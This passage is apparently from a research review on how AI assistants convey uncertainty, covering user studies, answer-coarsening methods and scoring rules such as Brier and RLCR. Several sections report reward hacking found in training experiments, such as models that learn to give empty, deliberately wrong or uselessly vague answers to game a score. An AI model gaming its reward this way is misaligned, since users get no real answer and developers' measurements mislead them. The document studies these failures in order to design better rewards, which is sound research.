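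Participants were also less likely to adopt the AI's answer when its passages disagreed. Among those whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 switched when every passage gave the same answer, while 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer when three passages split two to one. Lee and colleagues interpret this as more critical reading. But participants resisted the majority about as often when it was right (11 of 38) as when it was wrong (5 of 16), so the disagreement seems to have made them more cautious but no better at judging which answer was correct.

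Participants also answered questions about what they had read, and their average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were correct, disagreement between two passages improved comprehension slightly, but disagreement among three did not. All these results come from a single question, so the advantage of two passages over three may not hold more widely.

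*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that showing several answers didn't significantly change how people saw the system. Some users compared the answers to check them, and one participant took disagreement between answers as a sign that the system was more knowledgeable.

People can overlook a conflict even within one answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Of the 12 wrong answers that came with explanations, three had explanations that contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

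Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred by chance in three questions, which may also have been easier in other ways. Participants still accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time when the same paragraph contained evidence against it. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest highlighting contradictions, and an assistant that shows several answers should probably point out where they conflict.

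The same experiment suggests that links to good sources help more than explanations do. Without sources, adding an explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources to a bare answer raised participants' accuracy from 67.2% to 73.4% when the AI was right and from 21.8% to 31.8% when it was wrong. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

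### Confidence labels and opposing arguments

A simpler option is to give one answer and label it with a level of confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This*, interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some saw a high- or low-confidence label, some saw a percentage (85% or 30%), and some saw sources, with or without wording that expressed confidence or doubt. Others saw no indicator. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others.

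The indicators had little effect. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence 3.77 on average, and those marked low confidence 3.62. Across all versions, participants rated low-confidence answers well above the midpoint, even though low confidence meant 30% in the percentage version. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust. The weak effect beforehand is the bigger problem, since nobody needs a confidence label after seeing the correct answer.

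People initially trusted percentages the least, although most of those interviewed had preferred them to labels. Less trust isn't necessarily bad when many of the answers are wrong. A more basic problem was that the people interviewed disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and some as how closely it matched its source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, which would make a reader less likely to check it.

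Naming the event helps, as it does with the chance of rain. "A 90% chance that the council decides within 16 weeks" is clearer than "8 weeks (90% confident)".

Another approach is to give readers reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to believe it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge AI answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25:

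| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

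People who saw a one-sided argument were more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. When they saw arguments on both sides, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw only the answer. Showing the full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy, but almost entirely because people accepted more right answers.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they have too little data to support this. Each group made about 200 judgments, so the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% could easily be chance, and they report no significance tests for it. They also say that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that measure, false trust was highest when people saw the answer alone, at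 47.3%, compared with 40.9% when they saw arguments on both sides.

The idea still deserves a larger test. For the planning question, an assistant could give reasons to expect a decision in eight weeks and reasons it might take longer. This would help only if the reasons came from evidence, because a model can produce a plausible argument for either side of almost anything.

### The case against rounding

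Gregory Lewis objects in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that giving a coarser answer throws information away. If someone's best guess is a 12% chance of famine, rounding it to 10% changes the figure by a sixth, and the error carries over into any calculation that uses the rounded figure. Rounding also doesn't tell the reader how uncertain the guess is, since "10%" might be rough or exact.

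Lewis would keep the 12% and add how easily it could change, for example by saying that another five hours' work would probably move it by six percentage points. Lewis calls this the estimate's resilience. A 50% chance that a coin will land heads is very resilient, unlike a 50% guess about whether it is morning in an unfamiliar place, which a quick search would move close to 0% or 100%.

The evidence on rounding is mixed. In the forecasting research Lewis cites, rounding to the nearest 10% significantly worsened the scores of the best forecasters but not of the others. Lewis suspects the others also lost some accuracy, but too little for the researchers to detect. Commenters on the essay pointed out that rounding to the nearest 10% technically keeps half the information, and that this half is much more valuable than the other. Lewis agreed, and also accepted that a rough figure is enough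 when little depends on it, such as when telling a friend you'll be back in 15 minutes.

The objection is strongest for probabilities. A reader given "12%" already knows that the famine may not happen, whereas a reader given only "1823" can't tell that the mill's date is in doubt. Lewis's advice suggests replacing "the 1820s" with "most likely 1823, but I'm only 30% sure of the year and 80% sure of the decade", though it doesn't support giving the year alone. For the homeowner, an assistant might say that there is a 60% chance of a decision within nine weeks, and that the planning officer's opinion of the drawings could raise that chance to about 90% or lower it to about 15%.

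That answer is more useful than "within four months", but the reader has to remember the qualification, and the assistant has to know how far its estimate could move. The ranges models state are usually too narrow, so their estimates of resilience might be falsely precise as well.

### What developers ask of their models

The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic are compatible with most of these formats. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec advises assistants to mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. By that standard, an assistant should mention the slower decisions if the homeowner is about to book a builder, but may not need to if the homeowner is only curious. The Model Spec also allows ranges and round numbers, which covers three of the five answers above.

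Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty, which is a reason to avoid answering with only "8 weeks", or with "it depends on the council" when the assistant has the council's records.

Such rules can get an assistant to state a range, but they can't ensure that the range is wide enough. An assistant could follow both documents as well as its training allows and still tell the homeowner that there is a 90% chance of a decision in 7 to 9 weeks.

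## Methods that make an answer only as specific as the evidence allows

Written rules leave the assistant to judge how specific to be, but several research groups have built procedures that make this choice for each claim. If the evidence for "1823" is too weak, the procedure broadens the claim to "the 1820s" and then, if necessary, to "the nineteenth century", stopping at the first version that is likely enough to be true. Each broader claim is at least as likely as the one it replaces, because it is true whenever the narrower one is.

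Deleting "1823" would also remove the possible error, but the reader would lose the decade. Adding "possibly" would leave the doubtful year in place. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, treat "I don't know" as the least specific claim on the same scale, one that rules nothing out.

### Measuring how specific an answer is

Most tests of factual knowledge can't reward a well-chosen but less specific answer, because they compare it with reference answers at only one level of detail. Yona and colleagues give the example of a question about where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters. If the reference answer is "Barbican Centre", an exact-match grader marks "London" wrong, although the Barbican Centre is in London. If "London" were added to the accepted answers, the exact location would get no extra credit.

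Yona and colleagues therefore gave each question a list of correct answers ordered from fine to coarse. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list, and a separate score measures how informative it is:

informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

Here, i is the answer's position on the list, and λ sets how quickly the score falls. If λ is 0.5, "Westcliff-on-Sea" scores 1, "Essex" 0.61 and "England" 0.37. A wrong answer scores 0. The researchers built such lists for 12,452 questions, with about three answers each.

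They used the lists to test a coarsening method called DRAG, which samples several answers and has a language model state what they have in common. Given three different dates in 1958, it should return "1958". PaLM 2-M, the smaller of the two models they tested, was wrong on 50% of questions when it answered normally. Either inviting it to say "I don't know" or using DRAG cut errors to 35–37%. But with the invitation, the model abstained on about 20% of questions. With DRAG, it abstained on 7% and gave correct but coarse answers to another 20%.

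An automatic measure of similarity to the exact answer can't replace these lists. One such measure averaged 0.83 for exact answers, 0.28 for correct coarse ones and 0.26 for wrong ones, so it barely distinguished coarse answers from errors. The lists also have a weakness, because coarse answers are easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" for the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name, even with no other information about the person.

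Ellinger and Groh score dates by how far they narrow down a period of 1,000 years. On their scale, an exact day scores 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0. In the village mill example, "1823" has an expected score of −0.54 and "the 1820s" has 0.09. "The nineteenth century" has the highest, at 0.18, because it is certain. That would be a poor answer for someone who already knows which century the mill is from, but the scale is fixed, so the score would be the same.

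Specificity is harder to measure in free text, which has no ready-made list of levels. Granuscore, the measure from Ellinger and colleagues, relies on a general-purpose hierarchy of word meanings and may work less well in specialized fields. When Ellinger and Groh compared it with human judgments of which answer was more specific, its agreement was 0.26, lower than for word count. Combining Granuscore with word count raised agreement to 0.48.

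Earlier researchers saw too little detail as the problem. *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models completing sentences such as "Toronto is located in" gave "Ontario" a higher probability than "Canada". On average, the more specific answer was more probable only 57–63% of the time, depending on the model, and the paper proposed ways to raise that figure. The models were small and predate today's assistants.

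### Setting the level with a statistical guarantee

Jiang and colleagues use questions with known answers to decide how far to broaden a claim. Their method takes in a question and produces one claim:

1. A model answers the question 100 times.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning, and the program counts each group.
3. Starting from the most common group, the program adds other groups, choosing those closest in meaning first. This produces a series of sets, each containing the one before.
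4. For each set, the second model writes a claim that fits all the answers in the set and, ideally, none of the others.
5. The program picks the narrowest claim that covers a required number of the 100 answers.

Suppose the model dates the mill to 1823 in 40 answers, 1821 in 20, 1826 in 30 and 1817 in 10. "1823" covers 40 answers, "the early 1820s" covers 60, "the 1820s" covers 90, and "the 1810s or 1820s" covers all 100. If the claim must cover at least 70 answers, the program returns "the 1820s", the most specific claim that does.

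Nothing so far ensures that a claim covering 70 answers is true, since the model could be wrong 100 times. The required number therefore comes from a test called calibration. The researchers try many possible numbers on a set of questions with known answers and keep only those that satisfy this guarantee:

P(error rate on new questions ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and α is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails because the calibration questions happened to be easy. Suppose ε is 20%, α is 5%, and there are 1,000 calibration questions. If a setting produces 170 errors, it passes, because a setting with a true error rate of 20% would do that well only about 1% of the time. If it produces 195 errors, it fails. Its measured error rate is below 20%, but that could easily be luck.

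The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Jiang and colleagues met this condition by randomly splitting each collection of questions into a calibration half and a test half. Developers can't control users' questions this way. A setting calibrated on questions about famous people's birthdays has no guarantee for questions about village mills. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate, so an overall rate of 20% could combine 5% on well-known facts with 60% on obscure ones.

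Within these limits, the method worked. The researchers applied it to Llama 3 8B, a small model, on SimpleQA, a collection of short questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-4, and on 4,289 questions that people had typed into Google. Accuracy on the test half of each set stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA it was also close to the guaranteed minimum, so the program had not broadened the answers much more than necessary. Telling the model to be less specific worked less well, and the model often just replaced names with "someone" or "something".

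Jiang and colleagues also report that the small model's broadened answers were more accurate than those of GPT-4o, which got 38.2% of SimpleQA right in earlier research. But that research used a stricter grader, while Jiang and colleagues instructed theirs to accept "Something" when the right answer is "Lion", so the comparison is weak evidence of which model gives better answers.

### Coarsening parts of a long answer

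A biography can contain dozens of claims, and most readers wouldn't want all of them to become vague because a few are doubtful. Selective abstraction, the method from Goren and colleagues, takes in a finished answer and a confidence threshold, and broadens only the claims that fall below the threshold:

1. The model splits its answer into single claims, typically 50 to 60 of them.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
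3. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of broader versions and rates those too.
4. The program keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
5. The model combines the selected claims into a new answer.

The researchers measured two things about the result. Risk is the share of claims that an automated fact-checker couldn't support from Wikipedia. Coverage is the share of the original information that remains. To calculate it, they estimated how much each claim narrows down the possibilities:

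information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that kind)

The public database Wikidata listed about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. These counts are rough, since Wikidata omits most people. When an AI system with web access made its own estimates, its scores were within 0.05 of the Wikidata ones only about half the time.

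Raising the threshold reduces both risk and coverage. Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under the curve means fewer errors, on average, for the same amount of information. For biographies written by GPT-5.2, the area was 36% smaller when the program broadened doubtful claims than when it deleted them. Across five models, the average reduction was 21% for biographies and 13% for answers on other subjects.

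Selective abstraction outperformed a simpler method, in which the model freely rewrote each doubtful claim, by only 7–8% on average, and it had no advantage for one model's biographies. Working claim by claim may therefore matter more than having a series of broader versions to choose from.

Users can also set a target risk and have the program find the threshold by calibration. On average, the resulting risk was close to the target. The guarantee assumes that the claims in new answers resemble those in the calibration answers and that their order doesn't matter. But claims from one answer can share an error. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of a biography it writes will be wrong.

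### A biography at two thresholds

One of Goren and colleagues' examples is a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model. The table follows five of its claims through selective abstraction at thresholds of 75 and 98:

| Original claim | Threshold 75 | Threshold 98 | Correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born August 4, 1899 | Born in the 1890s | Born in the 1890s | Born July 7, 1899 |
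| Born in St. Paul, Minnesota | Unchanged | Dropped | Born in New York City |
| Directed *The Diary of Anne Frank* (1959) | Directed it in the 1950s | Dropped | George Stevens directed it |
| Nominated for an Oscar for directing *The Philadelphia Story* | Unchanged | Received "nominations and awards" | The original is right |
| Died August 11, 1993 | Unchanged | Was "an older adult" at the end of his life | Died January 24, 1983 |
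| **Whole answer: risk** | **38%** | **17%** | |
| **Whole answer: coverage** | **68%** | **18%** | |

The original answer had a risk of 70%. The method worked as intended on the birth date, because the model had the wrong day and month but the right decade. Broadening the date of *The Diary of Anne Frank* did not fix the error, which was in the director and not the year. The date of death was wrong by a decade but passed the threshold of 75 because the model assigned it high confidence.

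At 98, nearly all the errors are gone, but Cukor's best-known film in the table is gone too. The model also garbled the text when reassembling it, referring to a film that "paired Katharine Hepburn with the role of Woman of the Year". Such damage seems uncommon. Language models checked 500 reassembled answers and judged that about 96% of the selected claims were intact.

The procedure also raised the average time gpt-oss-120b took to produce a biography from 109 to 281 seconds in a small test.

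### Training a model to control its own detail

Training could avoid the extra steps. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to take a question and an accuracy target, such as 90% of facts correct, and directly write an answer that meets the target. They call this factuality-controlled generation.

To create the training examples, the researchers had the model write a biography and rate its confidence in each fact. They then removed the least certain facts one at a time until the share supported by Wikipedia reached a target, and GPT-4 turned the remaining facts back into prose. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 training examples. Because the procedure removes only as many facts as necessary, the model should learn to meet each target while losing as little content as possible.

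The researchers tested the model on biographies of 183 other people. The table shows how often its answers met the target:

| Target | No target stated | Target stated, no training | Target stated, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of facts correct | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% of facts correct | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% of facts correct | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Stating the target did not help without training. Training helped, but at every target, more than three quarters of answers still fell short. The last column also shows that a user who wanted 90% would have done better to request 100%, since an answer with no errors meets the 90% target too. The trained model responds to the stated target, but not accurately enough for users to take it literally.

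Unlike the other two methods, this one deletes doubtful facts instead of broadening them. Gong and colleagues measure content by counting facts, so "born in 1899" and "born in the 1890s" count equally. They suggest more varied kinds of editing as a next step.

Ellinger and Groh did train models to broaden their answers. Their training examples gave the most specific date or place that met their 80% threshold for agreement between samples, and "I don't know" if none did. They compared the results with a blunt rule that cuts every date to one fixed level, such as the year, chosen afterwards to give each model its best score. The table uses their scale for dates, multiplied by 100:

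| Model | Before training | Best fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Training clearly worked better than a fixed level of specificity for two models, but for the largest one, always giving just the year would have worked better. On questions about other subjects, Gemma's answer was better before training than after it in 1,103 cases. In 916 of them, training had replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh suspect that requiring only 80% agreement may have encouraged the model to answer too often.

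### Poor confidence estimates

All these methods depend on knowing which claims are doubtful. When Goren and colleagues compared a correct claim with an incorrect one from gpt-oss-120b, the model's stated confidence was higher for the correct claim 74% of the time. A score based on the probability that the model would call the claim "True" was higher for the correct claim only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Gong and colleagues used that kind of score to choose which claims to delete. It may work better for Mistral 7B, but if it doesn't, their training examples lost many correct claims along with the incorrect ones.

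Sampling many answers has a different weakness, since a model can repeat the same error every time. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) tries to improve the confidence estimates by training models to state their confidence in each claim as they reason and rewarding them when that confidence matches the facts. Better estimates would help any of these methods, but they would still keep a wrong claim if the model was confident in it.

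### True but useless claims

The easiest way to avoid errors is to say almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence. At the highest level they show, the model changed the number of One-Day Internationals played by the cricketer Carl Rackemann from ten to "a positive integer". In an example from Goren and colleagues, a user asks why a friend has stopped replying after an argument. The original answer suggests the friend might be upset, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 75, it becomes "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion."

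Grading only for accuracy can reward answers that are too vague to be useful, and some reward models already favor vague answers. Goren and colleagues therefore also tested usefulness. They gave language models 100 pairs of original and coarsened answers, let them look up facts, and asked which answer would help the user more. The models chose the coarsened answer 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. But when the answers came from GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the five models in the main comparison of biographies, they preferred the original 12 to 3. GPT-5.2's original and coarsened answers often had similar accuracy, so coarsening removed details without removing many errors. If this pattern holds for newer models, coarsening every answer could do more harm than good, and developers might want to reserve it for obscure subjects.

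### Hidden disagreement

A broad claim can also leave out the most useful part of the evidence. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "When did Brexit happen?", for which the sampled answers include "2020", "2019" and "2016". The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in 2016 and left in 2020. A claim that covers all three answers, such as "in the late 2010s or 2020", is true in a sense, but the user needs to know there were two events.

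When sources conflict, a broad answer can hide two separate possibilities, as the 7 cm average did in the snow forecast. Suppose a parish record dates the village mill to 1821 and a deed dates it to 1828. "The 1820s" covers both dates but suggests a vague memory of the decade, when there are two exact records and one of them is probably wrong. If the assistant mentioned the conflict, a local historian could investigate it.

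An answer such as "either 1821 or 1828" would be honest and more informative than a vaguer one, but current measures can discourage it. For example, Ellinger and Groh's scoring can't evaluate answers that offer conflicting alternatives. Training a model to score well on such a measure wouldn't reward those answers.

### Users who ask again

All these methods were tested on single questions, but a user who is told "the 1820s" can ask, "Which year?" If the assistant then says "1823", it has only delayed the false precision. The user may even find the year more convincing, because they have seen the assistant be careful and may assume it has now checked.

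Repeating the question can have the same effect. Suppose training has taught an assistant to give the decade 90% of the time and the year 10% of the time. A user who asks seven times has a 52% chance of getting a year at least once. Someone who wants a year will probably stop there, although that year is no more likely to be right than if the assistant had given it the first time.

Refusing to name a year would be unhelpful, especially if the user needs one for a form. The assistant could instead follow Lewis's advice and give 1823 with its 30% chance of being right. This brings back the exact figure that coarsening was meant to remove, but the user now knows how far to trust it.

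## Rewards that make false precision costly

Under right-or-wrong grading, an assistant that answers "1823" gets the same score whether or not it adds that the year has only a 30% chance of being right. Developers can change this by having the model state its confidence and making the reward depend on it, but they have to choose the formula carefully because some reasonable-looking ones reward exaggerated confidence.

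### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose the penalty is the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that states 80% confidence in "the 1820s" gets a penalty of 0.2 if the decade is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. If the true chance is 80%, the average penalty is 0.32. If the model states 100% instead, the penalty is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.2, so overstating its confidence lowers its average penalty.

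The Brier score, from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on checking weather forecasts, squares the gap. If an answer has a true probability p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last part, p(1 − p), is the same whatever confidence the model states. The part before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest figure has the lowest expected penalty. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, like the CRPS used to train some weather models. For "1823", the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.70 for stating 100%. It is 0.25 for stating either 10% or 50%, because underconfidence is penalized as much as overconfidence of the same size.

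The Brier score doesn't give a model any reason to choose a good answer, though. A model that wrongly dates the mill to 1066 with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on this score alone, and its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence.

### Adding a reward for being right

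Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), avoids this by giving one point for a correct answer and then subtracting the Brier penalty. The expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

An honest model states a confidence q equal to its probability p of being correct, so its expected reward is p². Because p² rises with p, the most likely answer still earns the most. If "1823" has a 30% chance of being right, giving it with 30% confidence has an expected reward of 0.09, compared with 0.01 for a year honestly given a 10% chance and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Claiming to be certain of 1823 has an expected reward of −0.40.

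The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it does not work here because its penalties have no upper limit. A model that honestly reports a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.3 points for correctness but loses an average of 0.61 to the penalty, so it would score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The same is true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small game in which the model had to predict the next draw from five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not do this and performed only slightly worse than the Brier version.

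The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. The researchers trained one version on mathematics problems and another on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong training. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

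| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other collections | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other collections | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

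MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%. That figure fits the first row, where the test questions resembled the training questions. On unfamiliar collections the error only halved, leaving a gap of 21 percentage points, which is still large. Ordinary training, however, increased the calibration error on the six other collections from the 0.40 measured before any of this training. Isha Puri, one of the researchers, said, "The models become more capable and more overconfident at the same time."

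The reward mattered much more than the instructions. When the researchers told the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip that analysis, its error rose only to 0.09, and its answers were less than half as long. RLCR helped less with the newer Qwen3-8B, reducing its error on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23.

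RLCR models could still give inconsistent confidence scores. The researchers sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each different answer. The total should not exceed 100%, but it often did on unfamiliar questions. For example, a model might give 60% confidence to 1823 and 60% to 1826.

A model can also be calibrated without being informative. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers are doubtful. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined several rewards and then removed them one at a time. In mathematics training, removing the Brier reward did little or no harm, while removing a reward for coverage did the most damage. The paper concludes that the Brier reward alone doesn't teach a model to be more confident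 in answers that are more likely to be right.

### Putting a price on grain

RLCR rewards a model for reporting calibrated confidence, but its effect on how specific the answers are depends on what the grader accepts. If the grader accepts only an exact year, a model that is 30% sure of 1823 should answer "1823" and report 30% confidence. If the grader accepts any true answer, the model should say "the nineteenth century", which it can be certain of and which earns a full point.

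To make the decade the best answer, a developer has to set a value for each grain. Suppose a correct year earns 1 point, a correct decade 0.5, an error −1, and "I don't know" 0. The expected rewards are:

- "1823": 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4
- "The 1820s": 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- "I don't know": 0

The table adds "the nineteenth century" and compares this reward with the others. For RLCR, it assumes that the model states its confidence honestly.

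| Reward | "1823" | "The 1820s" | "The nineteenth century" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the exact year counts, errors are free | **0.30** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RLCR, only the exact year counts | **0.09** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RLCR, any true answer counts | 0.09 | 0.64 | **1.00** | 0 |
| Year 1, decade 0.5, century 0, error −1 | −0.40 | **0.20** | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but error −3 | −1.80 | −0.20 | **0** | **0** |

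If stronger evidence raised the probability of 1823 above 60%, the year would be a better answer than the decade. If the penalty for an error were 3 points, even the decade would be too risky, and the model should abstain.

Naming the century gets no credit here because we assumed the user already knows it. If it got a credit of just 0.25, it would score higher than naming the decade, as it does on Ellinger and Groh's scale. A developer therefore has to decide what information counts as new to the user.

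Another test by Ellinger and Groh shows how easily a scoring rule can reward empty answers. The rule ranked a correct answer above an abstention, an abstention above an error, and the more specific of two correct answers above the other. Generic answers such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training. Avoiding errors was enough because the rule counted wins without measuring how much the reader learned.

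Another option is to ask for confidence at several levels of precision and add up the Brier penalties. A model that honestly states 30% for 1823 and 80% for the 1820s has an expected total penalty of 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37. Each expected penalty is lowest when the model states its actual confidence, so the total is too. This would train a model to give the kind of answer Lewis recommends, with the exact year and its uncertainty together. But the developer has to choose the levels in advance, because a model that could choose its own would pick ones at which it was certain.

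### A penalty tied to a threshold

A user may simply want answers that are likely enough to be right. If they set a minimum confidence t, the matching reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. An answer with probability p then has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected reward for answering is positive only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. The answer "the 1820s" is worth giving at 75%, where its expected reward is 0.2, but not at 90%, where it would lose a point on average.

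The threshold penalty works as intended only if a correct answer earns full credit. If a correct decade earns only half a point and a wrong one loses one point, the model should give the decade only when it is more than 67% likely to be right, instead of 50%. A developer who combines the threshold penalty with partial credit for less specific answers has to adjust for this, or the model will abstain more often than users asked.

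Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model the threshold as part of the question. In an early attempt to train a model this way, the model abstained equally often whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to the training algorithm. For each question, the algorithm takes a group of the model's answers, typically eight, and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread of the rewards. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the spread produces the same scores whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 or 1. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the model got almost no information about the threshold.

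Leaving out the division solved that problem but exposed another. The penalty grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 100%, so a few very strict questions could dominate training. Multiplying every reward by 1 − t limits the penalty without changing when the model should answer, but doing this from the start made the thresholds too hard to tell apart. He and colleagues therefore began with the unscaled rewards and gradually moved to the scaled ones.

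As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to abstaining on 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. Obscure facts were much harder. On SimpleQA Verified, even the larger 30-billion-parameter model missed the requested accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, although the thresholds averaged only 45%. It usually met the thresholds on competition mathematics. A model can often detect an error in a calculation, but it may have no indication that a date it recalls is false.

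He and colleagues also prove that the RLCR reward is exactly twice the threshold reward averaged over every threshold t from 0 to 1. In this proof, a model states a confidence of c, and we use its answer whenever c is at least t. With the smaller rewards, a correct answer then scores 1 − t and an error scores −t. A threshold therefore suits an assistant when the user's level of caution is known, and RLCR suits it otherwise.

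### Scoring a range

For numerical ranges, statisticians use the interval score, in which lower is better:

interval score = width + (2/α) × miss

The miss is how far the true value lies outside the range, or zero if it is inside. α is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside the range, so it is 0.2 for an 80% range and 0.05 for a 95% range.

The factor 2/α gives the right width the best expected score. Raising the top of a range by one unit always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty for missing by 2/α whenever the true value lies above the range. The added width and the expected reduction are equal when the chance of that is α/2. The same applies at the bottom, so the best 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side.

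Most of Yaniv and Foster's respondents, who knew that the United Nations had 159 members, preferred the estimate "140 to 150", which misses by 9, to "50 to 300", which includes the correct number.

| Confidence requested | Cost per unit of miss | "140 to 150" | "50 to 300" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | **100** | 250 |
| 90% | 20 | **190** | 250 |
| 95% | 40 | 370 | **250** |

When a proper scoring rule is set below 92.5%, the narrow range scores better even though it is wrong, and the wider range scores better only above that level. Most respondents therefore agreed with the rule at 80% or 90%. Someone has to decide how heavily to penalize a miss before the rule can rank the two estimates. A miss of nine countries hardly matters in a quiz, but a five-foot error in a flood forecast can cost a city billions of dollars.

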